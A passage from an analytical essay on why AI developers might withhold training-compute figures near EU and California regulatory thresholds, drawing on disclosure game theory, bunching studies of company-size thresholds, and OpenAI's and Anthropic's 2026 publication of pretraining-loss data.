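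The middle equilibrium is unstable and acts as a tipping point. Suppose buyers start by paying 22 for a silent developer's model. The models of the developers that stay silent at that price are worth 23 on average, so the price rises. More strong developers then stay silent, which raises the price further, until it reaches 40. If buyers instead start at 18, the silent developers' models are worth about 16 on average. The price falls, the developers over the line begin to disclose, and the price settles at 8.

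Whether an AI developer discloses could depend on what other developers do. If most leading companies publish how much compute they use, people will wonder what is wrong with one that doesn't. Once several respected companies stop, silence looks normal and the next company loses less by stopping too. A regulator could see companies disclose in one period and stay silent in another under the same law, even if compliance costs haven't changed.

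The example also assumes that developers can't change their capability. A developer at 61 that could cheaply reduce its capability to 59 and disclose that would keep 51, compared with 40 for staying silent. Companies near other kinds of threshold do make themselves smaller, so a lack of disclosures just over a line may mean that few models are there.

### How much regulation has to cost

With the other numbers unchanged, if the regulatory cost is below about 34, the only equilibrium is the open one, in which every developer over the line discloses. Between 34 and 44, the outcome can be openness or silence, depending on expectations. Above 44, some developers over the line are certain to stay silent. A model at the line is worth 60 to buyers, so in this example regulation has to take more than half of that value before a developer at the line can gain by staying silent.

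California's law probably costs a large frontier developer far less than half of what a leading model is worth. Its fines are small next to such a developer's revenue, and most of its duties consist of writing and following documents. The European duties and penalties are heavier, but they probably also cost far less than half of a leading model's value.

But the example overstates what a developer loses by staying silent, because it assumes buyers know nothing about a silent developer. Customers can try a real model or look up its scores. Suppose such tests have already shown that a model's capability is between 55 and 65. Buyers would pay at least 55 for it, so the developer loses at most 10 by withholding the exact figure. If regulation would cost a developer over the line more than 10, it does better by staying silent.

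Training compute is probably the fact that a developer loses least by withholding. Most customers care what a model can do and have little reason to care how much compute went into training it. Benchmark scores, however, help sell the model. So even a modest regulatory burden could lead a developer to withhold its compute figure while advertising its scores, especially under laws that define the line by compute.

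### What we should see near a line

If this explanation is right, the share of developers that disclose should drop suddenly at a regulatory line, which rivalry alone would not cause. The drop should appear in disclosure of the facts that place a model over the line. A developer that hides its compute for regulatory reasons has much less reason to hide something like how well its model translates Portuguese.

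Disclosure is likely to resume well above the line. The company with the most capable model has the most to gain from telling customers and investors, and its size may be so obvious that silence wouldn't keep regulators away. How far above the line developers stay silent depends on how the duties are set, because duties that grow with capability would give larger developers a reason to stay quiet too.

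Developers slightly below the line should be willing to say so. In the example, those from 48 to 60 disclose even when silence is common. Weaker developers stay silent because buyers would pay them too little to make the proof worthwhile.

Another way to test this argument is to compare disclosure before and after a rule takes effect. In the example, only developers below 16 are silent without regulation. If the rule tips the market into its most silent equilibrium, another 56 out of every 100 developers stop disclosing. Of these, 24 are over the line and 32 are below it. The 32 have no obligations under the rule, but they can now hide among stronger companies and save the cost of disclosure. A rule aimed at the most capable developers could leave the public knowing less about ordinary ones.

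Developers are likely to start reacting when they learn where the line will be, because they can't take back a published figure. In Europe, they would therefore be more likely to start in December 2023, when the threshold was agreed, than in August 2026, when enforcement starts.

A proposed rule can also encourage disclosure. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) found that firms facing the threat of a disclosure law may volunteer more information to persuade the government that the law is unnecessary, though mostly just enough to prevent it. An AI developer might therefore become more open while legislators debate a transparency law, and disclose less about its compute once a compute line is settled. A simple comparison of disclosures before and after the law could miss both changes.

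The regulatory reason for silence should weaken once a developer admits it is over the line. A provider that has notified the Commission already has the European duties, and publishing its compute would not add to them. The same is true in California of a company that has published a framework as a large frontier developer. If such companies still withhold their compute, they may fear a higher line elsewhere or extra questions from officials, but competition becomes the more plausible explanation.

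### A regulator that notices who is silent

So far the regulator in the example has ignored silence. It could remove the reward for silence by treating every silent developer as over the line and making it bear the cost of 36. When buyers pay 40 for a silent developer's model, a developer at 70 would then keep only 4 by staying silent and 26 by disclosing. It would disclose, as would every other developer over the line. The price of a silent developer's model would then collapse, and even the weakest developers would pay the 8 to prove they were below the line.

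Real regulators have good reason to draw this conclusion. Once they rule out the companies with too few chips to train a large model, few weak developers remain that a strong one could be mistaken for. Silence from a company with a very large computing cluster would then be close to an admission that it has a strong model.

But suspicion is usually not enough to impose a legal duty. Declining to state a figure doesn't make a company a frontier developer under SB 53. If officials had to show that a developer was more likely than not over the line, silence alone would not meet that standard, even in the example's equilibrium where the most developers stay silent, because only a third of the silent developers there are over the line.

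The opponents in Wagenhofer's and Suijs's models already take silence into account. They work out the average value of the silent firms and act only if it is above the threshold. In the example, the averages are 8, 20 and 40, all below the threshold of 60. A regulator that reasoned like Suijs's opponent would leave the silent developers alone in each case, and all three equilibria would remain equilibria.

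Suijs also found an equilibrium in which silence over the line persists even though the opponent acts on it. With the example's other numbers, this requires a regulatory cost of at least 76. Every developer below 60 then discloses to escape the regulator. Those from 60 to 76 stay silent and bear the regulatory cost, because proving exactly how far over they are isn't worth another 8. A regulatory cost that high exceeds the value of most models in the example, so we should not expect to see this often. Still, the equilibrium means that a developer who stays silent just over a line may not have escaped regulation.

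At realistic costs, whether a developer gains from silence depends largely on how easily a regulator can prove what it suspects. In Europe, a silent developer is safe only until the Commission uses its power to demand the figure. A developer in California has a better chance of keeping the figure secret, but it has less to gain because the duties it would avoid are lighter.

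## Evidence from companies near accounting and merger thresholds

Governments have long exempted small companies from costly duties, so researchers can observe what firms do as they approach the limit of an exemption. A firm that wants to keep its exemption can stay small, underreport its size, or leave the regulated market. The research shows how far companies will go to avoid a duty, but much of it concerns company size rather than withheld information, because many of the companies had to publish the figure that determined whether they were exempt.

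### How to measure bunching

If a duty starts at 50 employees and no firm tries to avoid it, there should be about as many firms with 49 employees as with 50. Economists call an excess of firms just below a threshold *bunching*. To measure it, they have to estimate how many firms would have been just below the threshold without the rule.

*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) applies this approach to a US threshold of $75 million in *public float*, the market value of the shares that outsiders own. In practice, only companies at or above this threshold must have an outside auditor attest to their internal controls, the checks that keep their accounts accurate. This requirement is one of the costliest parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC repeatedly postponed it for smaller companies, and Congress exempted them permanently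 in 2010.

Dharmapala counted companies' annual reports in steps of $1 million of float, from $50 million to $150 million. He then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out those between $66 million and $83 million, which avoidance could have distorted. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicted 1,121 reports with a float between $66 million and $75 million. There were actually 1,272:

excess = 1,272 − 1,121 = 151

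expected reports per $1 million of float = 1,121 / 9 ≈ 125

bunching ratio = 151 / 125 ≈ 1.2

The excess therefore equals the number of reports expected in a range $1.2 million wide. If all companies responded to the line in the same way, those that would otherwise have had a float of up to $76.2 million moved below it. Dharmapala found no bunching before the Act and almost none after 2009.

Bunching alone doesn't show how much a rule costs, because few firms will bunch if compliance is cheap or if staying small is expensive. It's also impossible to tell from the count which of the 1,272 reports came from companies avoiding the line, or whether those companies shrank or merely measured their size differently. Companies that left the stock market to escape the rule aren't in the data.

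### Public companies that kept their float down

In the first years after the Act, a company that crossed the $75 million line could regain its exemption only if its revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. Companies just below the line therefore had a strong reason to stay there, while those already over it gained nothing by shrinking slightly. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) used companies over the line as a comparison group.

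The 2008 draft by Gao and colleagues covers 6,946 company-years from 1999 to 2001 and 2003 to 2005, and only companies with a market value of up to $150 million. It compares the difference between exempt and non-exempt companies before the Act with the difference afterwards. Relative to non-exempt companies, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float below $75 million a year later.

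Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3 per cent of total assets compared with smaller exempt companies, and the number of shares held by outsiders fell by about 4 per cent. Exempt companies also became more likely to pay cash to shareholders, which lowers the share price. The SEC measured float on the last business day of the second fiscal quarter. In a sample of 175 company-quarters, the share of bad news in exempt companies' press releases rose by 29 percentage points in that quarter, relative to the comparison group.

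These companies seem to have used disclosure to look smaller on the day their size was measured. An AI developer can't reduce its training compute by announcing bad news, but the European Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, which gives a developer below 10^25 FLOP a reason to publicize weak results.

Gao and colleagues did not try to establish why managers wanted to stay exempt. The managers may have wanted to save shareholders the cost of the audit, or they may have disliked having an auditor examine how they ran the company.

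*Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) used the bunching to estimate the cost of such rules. It studied three float thresholds: $25 million, below which companies could file simpler reports; $75 million; and $700 million, above which newly listed companies lose several exemptions. Companies mainly kept their float down by replacing equity with debt. This costs little for a company slightly over a threshold, but the cost rises quickly the more the company has to reduce its float. For a company that is indifferent between avoiding the rule and complying, the cost of the extra debt equals the cost of the rule.

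Ewens and colleagues' 2022 draft identifies the indifferent company by comparing the cumulative distribution of floats in years with the rule and years without it. Let A be the area between the two curves, and f the share of companies per $1 million of float without the rule. Without the rule, the indifferent company's float would be √(2A/f) above the line, before an adjustment for companies that can't respond. The draft's estimates of this float are $27 million for the $25 million line, $95 million for the $75 million line and $838 million for the $700 million line.

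In the draft's model, the cost of avoiding the $75 million line is proportional to (z − 75)²/z, where z is the float in millions that the company would choose without the rule. Ewens and colleagues estimated that the rule cost $122,000 a year for a company indifferent between complying and staying below the line. If companies differ only in size, one with z = 85 would stay below the line because avoiding the rule would cost it about $34,000 a year, while one with z = 105 would comply because avoidance would cost about $248,000. At the draft's 7 per cent discount rate, $122,000 a year has a present value of about $1.7 million, or 1.8 per cent of the indifferent company's market value. The published paper estimates that the three rules cost companies near the lines 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of their market value.

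Ewens and colleagues estimate that companies give up as much as $20 million of float, while Dharmapala estimates only $1.2 million. Dharmapala included the years after bunching had faded, as well as companies already over the line, which couldn't easily become exempt again. Ewens and colleagues studied 2003 to 2007 and only companies that had been below the line the year before. Their figure is probably a better guide to a company about to cross for the first time, but it depends on their estimate of what extra debt costs.

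Gao and colleagues also found lower investment near the threshold, but Ewens and colleagues found no change in investment or other operations. If Ewens and colleagues are right, companies avoided the rule almost entirely by changing their finances.

Avoidance also makes it harder to measure a rule's effect on the companies that comply. Iliev's *The effect of SOX section 404* (2010) compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line in 2004, but some of those below had made themselves small on purpose. Iliev therefore took 301 companies' floats from 2002, before they had a reason to manipulate the figure, and used them to predict which side of the line each would be on. The rule almost doubled audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. Ewens and colleagues calculate that the higher audit fees came to about $132,000 a year for a company the size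 of their indifferent one, which is close to their own estimate.

Companies reported much higher costs in an SEC survey that Ewens and colleagues cite. The median for companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million was $510,000 a year. The survey didn't subtract any benefits of compliance, but companies that want a lighter rule also have a reason to exaggerate. Investment fund advisers show a similar gap. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Cost of Private Fund Regulation* (2023), the bunching of advisers below a line of $150 million in assets implied a compliance cost of $54,000 a year. Most industry estimates were far higher.

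### Private companies that hid their profits

American securities rules combine disclosure with audits and other duties, so it is hard to tell which of these duties companies were avoiding. Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018), in *Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure*, could better separate disclosure from the other duties. In much of Europe, a small private company publishes only a short balance sheet, but a medium-sized one must also publish an income statement, which shows competitors how profitable it is. A company usually becomes medium-sized when it exceeds two of three limits, on assets, sales and employees, for two years in a row. Audits become compulsory at similar but not always identical limits.

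The study covers 12 countries from 2003 to 2011, with about 504,000 observations within 2 per cent of a limit. Governments changed the limits at different times, so Bernard and colleagues could check whether the excess of companies just below a limit moved when the limit did. At least 8 per cent of companies that would otherwise have been just over a limit stayed below it to avoid publishing an income statement. At least 4 per cent did so to avoid an audit. A requirement to publish a cash flow statement had no clear effect.

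Bernard and colleagues argue that the companies were hiding their finances from competitors. They had to prepare full accounts for their owners and the tax authorities anyway, so publishing them added almost no compliance cost. As private companies, they had no share price to protect, and their banks could get the figures privately. Avoidance of disclosure was more common among profitable and growing companies, which had more to lose if a competitor saw their results. It was also concentrated in the years after an EU directive put company filings on the internet, whereas avoidance of audits was not.

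Companies that kept their assets down gave up about 6.5 per cent of those assets on average. They could do this by selling customers' unpaid bills at a discount and repaying debt with the proceeds, which Bernard and colleagues estimate would cost about 8 per cent of earnings. This is strong evidence that proprietary costs matter, and more direct than the evidence from redacted contracts.

The study also qualifies the earlier prediction that rivalry should not cause a sudden change in disclosure at a line. That prediction holds only if the law doesn't force companies over the line to publish what rivals want to know. It therefore holds for training compute, which no AI law in force makes developers publish. But if the frameworks and risk summaries that California requires reveal something useful to competitors, fear of rivals could lead a developer to stay below California's line of 10^26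 operations.

### Mergers just below the notification line

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before a large merger but not before a small one, because Congress assumed that small mergers rarely harm competition. The economist Thomas Wollmann uses the term *stealth consolidation* for what can follow when that assumption fails. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains his argument that exempt deals can matter a great deal in markets made up of many small segments.

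*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) reports about 40 per cent more deals than expected with values just below the merger notification thresholds. According to a CLS Blue Sky Blog post of the same title (2021), which summarizes an earlier version of the paper, these deals had lower premiums and payment terms that left more room for judgement about the deals' value. For instance, if part of the price depends on the target's future sales, the two companies have to estimate what that part is worth, and they can choose a low estimate.

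After these deals, the acquirers' share values, profit margins and prices rose, and so did those of their competitors. One would expect higher prices from mergers that reduced competition and that the authorities might have challenged, so the acquirers probably wanted to avoid a review that could have stopped the deal. The cost of filling in forms doesn't seem a sufficient explanation, and fear of rivals can't explain the pattern, since the rivals benefited. An AI developer could have a similar motive in Europe, where the Commission can restrict or recall a model.

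A reporting threshold can also miss important deals that nobody has disguised. One US test uses the accounting value of the target's assets, which excludes most intangible assets, such as software and know-how that the target developed itself. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, found that thousands of acquisitions went unreported as a result.

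### French companies with 49 employees

France has a well-known peak of companies with exactly 49 employees. At 50, a company takes on duties involving worker representation, profit sharing and accounting, according to *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022). Economists have used the peak to estimate how much the rules hold back growth. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, fits a model to data on French firms from 2002 to 2007 and estimates the loss at less than 1 per cent of GDP if wages can adjust, and more than 5 per cent if wages can't fall.

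Such estimates can be wrong if companies with 49 employees on paper actually have more. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, found that a large proportion of employers manipulated the size they declared in tax documents. Declaring too few employees carried no substantial penalty and could let a company ignore the labour rules. Askenazy and colleagues also followed companies as they crossed the threshold and compared those on either side of it. The threshold seemed to have only limited effects on performance and potential growth, so the rules may cost the economy less than studies that assume full compliance suggest.

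Bernard and colleagues thought misreporting was uncommon among the private companies they studied, partly because tax authorities check their accounts and managers can face fines or prison. The two findings are compatible if companies misreport mainly figures that nobody checks, such as the number of employees on a French tax form. European developers report their training compute to an authority that can impose large fines but may not yet be able to check the figure, so their case falls between the checked accounts and the unchecked employee counts.

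### Companies that left the regime

Some companies avoid a disclosure duty by giving up whatever triggers it. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, studied the OTC Bulletin Board, an American quotation service for shares that aren't listed on an exchange. When a rule change required every company on the service to file regular reports with the SEC, the cost drove smaller companies off it. Their shares could often still trade elsewhere, because regulators didn't tie periodic disclosure to the rest of the over-the-counter market until a more recent reform, described in *When Disclosure Pays* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

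Other companies stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares continued to trade, which is known as "going dark". In 2003, the year after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 198 companies went dark, up from 67 in 2002, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?*. *Why do firms go dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) found that many of these companies had poor prospects, were in financial distress or faced higher compliance costs. It also found evidence that controlling insiders wanted to escape scrutiny and protect the private benefits they drew from the company, especially where investors had little protection.

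Share prices fell sharply when companies stopped filing public financial reports ("went dark"). Investors may have inferred that the companies had something to hide, as the unraveling argument predicts, or they may have expected the shares to be harder to sell.

Few successful companies seem to leave the stock market because of regulation. Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs had little influence on whether public companies went private. The costs had more effect on whether private companies listed, since a company that hasn't yet set up compliance systems can still avoid paying for them. But even removing all the measured costs would have raised a venture-backed company's annual chance of listing only from 0.95 to 1.4 per cent.

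How easily companies can leave a regulatory system also matters. Foreign companies had great difficulty ending their SEC registration until the agency simplified the process in 2007, and the number leaving then jumped, according to *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*.

### Which companies avoid lines, and why

The table compares the main findings. The percentages have different bases, so they can't be ranked against each other.

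| Line or regime | What companies did | How common it was | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US float of $75 million | Replaced equity with debt, released bad news | About 12% of reports just below the line, from Dharmapala | Compliance cost, perhaps also managers' dislike of scrutiny |
| European income statements | Reduced assets, sales or staff | At least 8% of those otherwise just over, from Bernard and colleagues | Fear of rivals |
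| European audits | The same | At least 4% of those otherwise just over, from Bernard and colleagues | Cost of the audit |
| US merger notification | Agreed lower deal values | About 40% more deals than expected just below, from Kepler and colleagues | Avoiding an antitrust review |
| French labour rules at 50 employees | Declared too few employees | A large proportion of employers, from Askenazy and colleagues | Avoiding labour duties at little risk |
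| SEC reporting | Stopped reporting | 198 companies in 2003, from Knowledge at Wharton | Compliance cost, distress, insiders avoiding scrutiny |

Most companies near a threshold don't avoid it, even where avoidance is common enough to measure. Those that do are usually within a few per cent of the threshold, or at most about a quarter above it, and have an easy way to get below it. Avoidance seems greatest where companies can change the reported figure without changing much else about the business, as in the merger and French studies.

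### How far the findings apply to AI

The first difficulty is that there are few AI models. Suppose we expected ten models just below 10^25 FLOP without regulation. An excess as large as Dharmapala's, about 13 per cent, would add one or two. But if models arrive independently, chance alone typically moves a count of ten up or down by about three. To distinguish an excess of 13 per cent from chance, we would need to expect about 220 models in that range. Even an excess of 40 per cent, as in the merger study, would require about 25.

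Outsiders also have to estimate most of the compute figures, so a model trained with 9.9×10^24 FLOP could appear on either side of the line. The securities researchers, by contrast, could read each company's exact float in its annual report. AI developers may therefore be bunching below the line without anyone being able to detect it, so finding no bunching would be weak evidence that they aren't avoiding the line.

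AI models also grow much faster than the companies in these studies. A company indifferent between staying below the $75 million line and crossing it would otherwise have had a float 27 per cent above the line. If AI developers were equally willing to scale down, those planning to use up to 1.27×10^25 FLOP would stay below the European line of 10^25. But if a developer doubles the size of its largest training run every six months, it grows by 27 per cent in about two months, so staying below the line would only briefly delay its first regulated model.

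A developer may most want to delay its first crossing of a regulatory line. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, model the French rules as a cost that a company pays once, when it first reaches 50 employees, plus a smaller continuing payroll tax. AI regulation probably has a similar cost structure, because a developer that has already hired evaluators and written a safety framework can reuse much of that work for its next model. We should therefore look for avoidance more among companies training their first model near a line than at OpenAI or Google. Bunching in the United States has faded, which suggests that avoidance could also become less common as compliance gets cheaper.

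AI developers have stronger commercial reasons to grow than most of these companies did. A public company that replaced equity with debt could carry on the same business, but a developer that uses less training compute usually gets a weaker model. In the earlier example, staying below the European line meant cutting the training text by 60 per cent, whereas the European private companies gave up only 6.5 per cent of their assets on average. A developer planning to use 1.05×10^25 FLOP might well cut its compute by 5 per cent, but one planning to use 2.4×10^25 is unlikely to cut more than half.

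Still, companies with a strong reason to grow can avoid crossing a line when they are close to it. Fund advisers earn more as their assets grow, yet some stayed below $150 million to save what seems to have been about $54,000 a year. In the earlier example with three outcomes, a developer at the line could gain from silence only if regulation cost more than half of a model's value. The American rules cost companies near the lines less than 2 per cent of their value, and some still avoided them. A small regulatory cost is enough to motivate avoidance when avoidance costs even less, and leaving a compute figure out of a model card costs almost nothing.

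The evidence on how companies choose to count is the most likely to apply to AI developers. Dharmapala cites a 2016 study by Feng Gao, which found that companies facing higher audit costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders to report a smaller float. European AI providers are allowed to choose how they calculate their compute. If a calculation from the model's size gives 9.7×10^24 FLOP and one from the hardware gives 1.04×10^25, a provider can report the lower figure without inventing anything. I think outright false figures are less likely from these providers than in French companies' employee counts, because the possible fines are much larger for AI providers.

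Splitting a company or model to stay below a threshold is harder than counting its size differently. A European company could escape all three size limits by dividing itself in two, but few did, because the new company needed its own accounts, invoices and payroll. The AI laws' counting rules also prevent a developer from getting below the line by dividing one model's training into stages. The developer could still train several specialized models, each below the line, but it would then have no single model that does everything.

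Training-compute thresholds also have a gap like the one in the merger rules, because they don't count the computation a model uses while it works on a task. That computation made a large difference in AISI's cyber tests. A developer could therefore offer a more capable system without crossing a threshold, even if it wasn't trying to avoid one.

The companies that gave up SEC reporting were often small or in trouble, so leading developers are unlikely to leave a market as large as the EU or California. But a developer can keep a single model out of the regime much more easily than a company can leave a stock market. If it uses the model only for its own research, which the EU's duties may not cover, it gives up sales revenue but can still use the model to speed up that research.

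## What developers have revealed about training compute and loss

AI developers have published too few compute figures for us to study them the way economists study company accounts. We can still compare the four explanations for silence with what developers published, when they published it, and what reasons they gave.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored leading AI companies on how much they publish. They draw up 100 indicators and ask each company for a report on its main model, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers then score each company and discuss the result with it, which gives the company a chance to disclose more. Nine of the 2025 indicators concern compute, including the hardware and the amount of computation used to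 build the model.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and how people use the models after release. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM rewrote the indicators for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and made several of them stricter, so a disclosure that earned a point in 2024 might not have earned one in 2025. It also scored four companies for the first time, and they did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall from 2024 would have been roughly half as large.

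Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74 per cent of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. Much of the earlier improvement had come from these reports, in which each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower marks in 2025. Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

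The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6×10^23 FLOP to train its model. In 2025 it disclosed no figure, although it still had the third-highest score. This change doesn't depend on how the team wrote its indicators. The 2024 figure was about a seventeenth of the European threshold, so the company seems to have had little to fear from a regulator. But it also had little to gain from continuing to publish, because nobody would have suspected it of exceeding the threshold.

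### OpenAI publishes its loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a figure that leading developers had almost always kept to themselves. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. The developer takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

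loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 per cent would have a loss of 0.69. At 25 per cent the loss would be 1.39. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released.

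Some of the acceleration could be measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledged having little test data. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely to explain the trend.

Pachocki published the figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to support his proposal that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate of progress since February, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

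He acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. OpenAI proposed a limit and published how close it was to that limit at the same time. If fear of regulation had governed the decision, we would expect OpenAI to keep this quiet, since other people might soon impose the limit on it. However, the limit would be voluntary, and OpenAI would have a say in where to put it.

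### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that developers rarely share this kind of data and said he was "responding in kind" by publishing Anthropic's loss curve.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's Chinese account of the post, gives a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model that Anthropic had released. Kaplan also included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Anthropic was using the November model internally. It scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

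The theory of uncertain information predicts that developers will say least about models that only their own staff use, but OpenAI and Anthropic both volunteered that they had such models.

Anthropic's lower numbers don't mean that its models predict text better. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out that the two companies used different test data. They also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 12, a company that splits the passage into 12 tokens reports a loss of 1.0, while one that splits it into 16 reports 0.75.

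Kaplan also wrote in the post that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them with considerably less. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, which California's law also counts.

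In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, explains the company's view that a regulatory line at 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, because so much recent progress has come from better algorithms rather than more compute. Kaplan went further and said that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any single training run. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments and synthetic data, but a law based only on the size of a single run wouldn't count most of that compute.

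McCandlish said that developers usually keep their compute secret for competitive reasons and that this disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively. He thought the issue had become too important for the company to stay silent. Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

The statement doesn't name the models or give a figure for any of them. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN's post that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being over 10^26. A single model over that line makes a company a frontier developer in California, so the statement doesn't establish whether the state's law covers Anthropic. It also doesn't show which Claude models are over the European threshold. A reader as skeptical as Grossman's buyer would assume that the most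 powerful models are over 10^26 and that several others are not far below it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check its statement. The company had an interest in persuading legislators that 10^26 is too high, and the statement supports that argument. But several of its staff know the true figures, and a false claim would embarrass the company if one of them contradicted it.

### What a loss figure leaves out

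Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's figures but objected to basing a limit on loss. His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from *reinforcement learning*, the later stage of training in which a developer rewards the model for doing tasks well. 机器之心 reports figures from his post that show how large this omission is.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capabilities index |
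|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. METR's analysis also suggests that loss doesn't track capability closely, since improvement in OpenAI's scores on the capabilities index has not sped up in 2026 nearly as much as improvement in its loss.

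Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test data diverge from that of the training data. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer that raised it to stay on the permitted side of a limit would lose almost nothing. But to get a worse score on a capabilities index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

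*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a capable model could have a high loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. One Z in the test data would therefore give an otherwise excellent model an infinite loss. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data. They still favour a loss limit, because they think developers could correct the standard over time and that even an incomplete one would slow progress.

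Researchers found the same weakness in company thresholds, where firms changed the number they reported instead of the business. Training compute is harder to distort because a developer has to buy it, although providers have some freedom in how they count it. Kaplan's third objection is that limiting only pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, and he thinks heavy reinforcement learning carries its own safety risks.

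### Asking for a lower line

The regulatory explanation predicts that developers below a line will be willing to say so, but not that one of them will then ask the government to lower the line to cover more of its own models.

Anthropic may simply believe what it says. A law that exempts some of the most capable models in the world because they were cheap to train isn't working as lawmakers intended, and Anthropic was in a position to know this was happening. The disclosure was the best evidence it could offer for its proposal.

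The lower threshold might also add little work for Anthropic. The European threshold is already 10^25, so the company has to meet that standard for models it sells there. It also has the staff to run evaluations and write safety documents. If an American law copied the European threshold, most of the extra work would be paperwork for models that Anthropic tests anyway.

Competitors might find the same duties more expensive. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. He said the bill, which used a line of 10^25, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. Established companies in many industries have supported rules that burden smaller rivals more than themselves, so it is reasonable to suspect the same here.

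McCandlish replies that the lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its capable models fall between 10^25 and 10^26, but he acknowledges that Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures. He and Sacks could both be right, because the line might cover more models from Anthropic than from anyone else and still be a heavier burden for a startup with one model and little revenue. Much would depend on whether the law also had a revenue test, as California's does.

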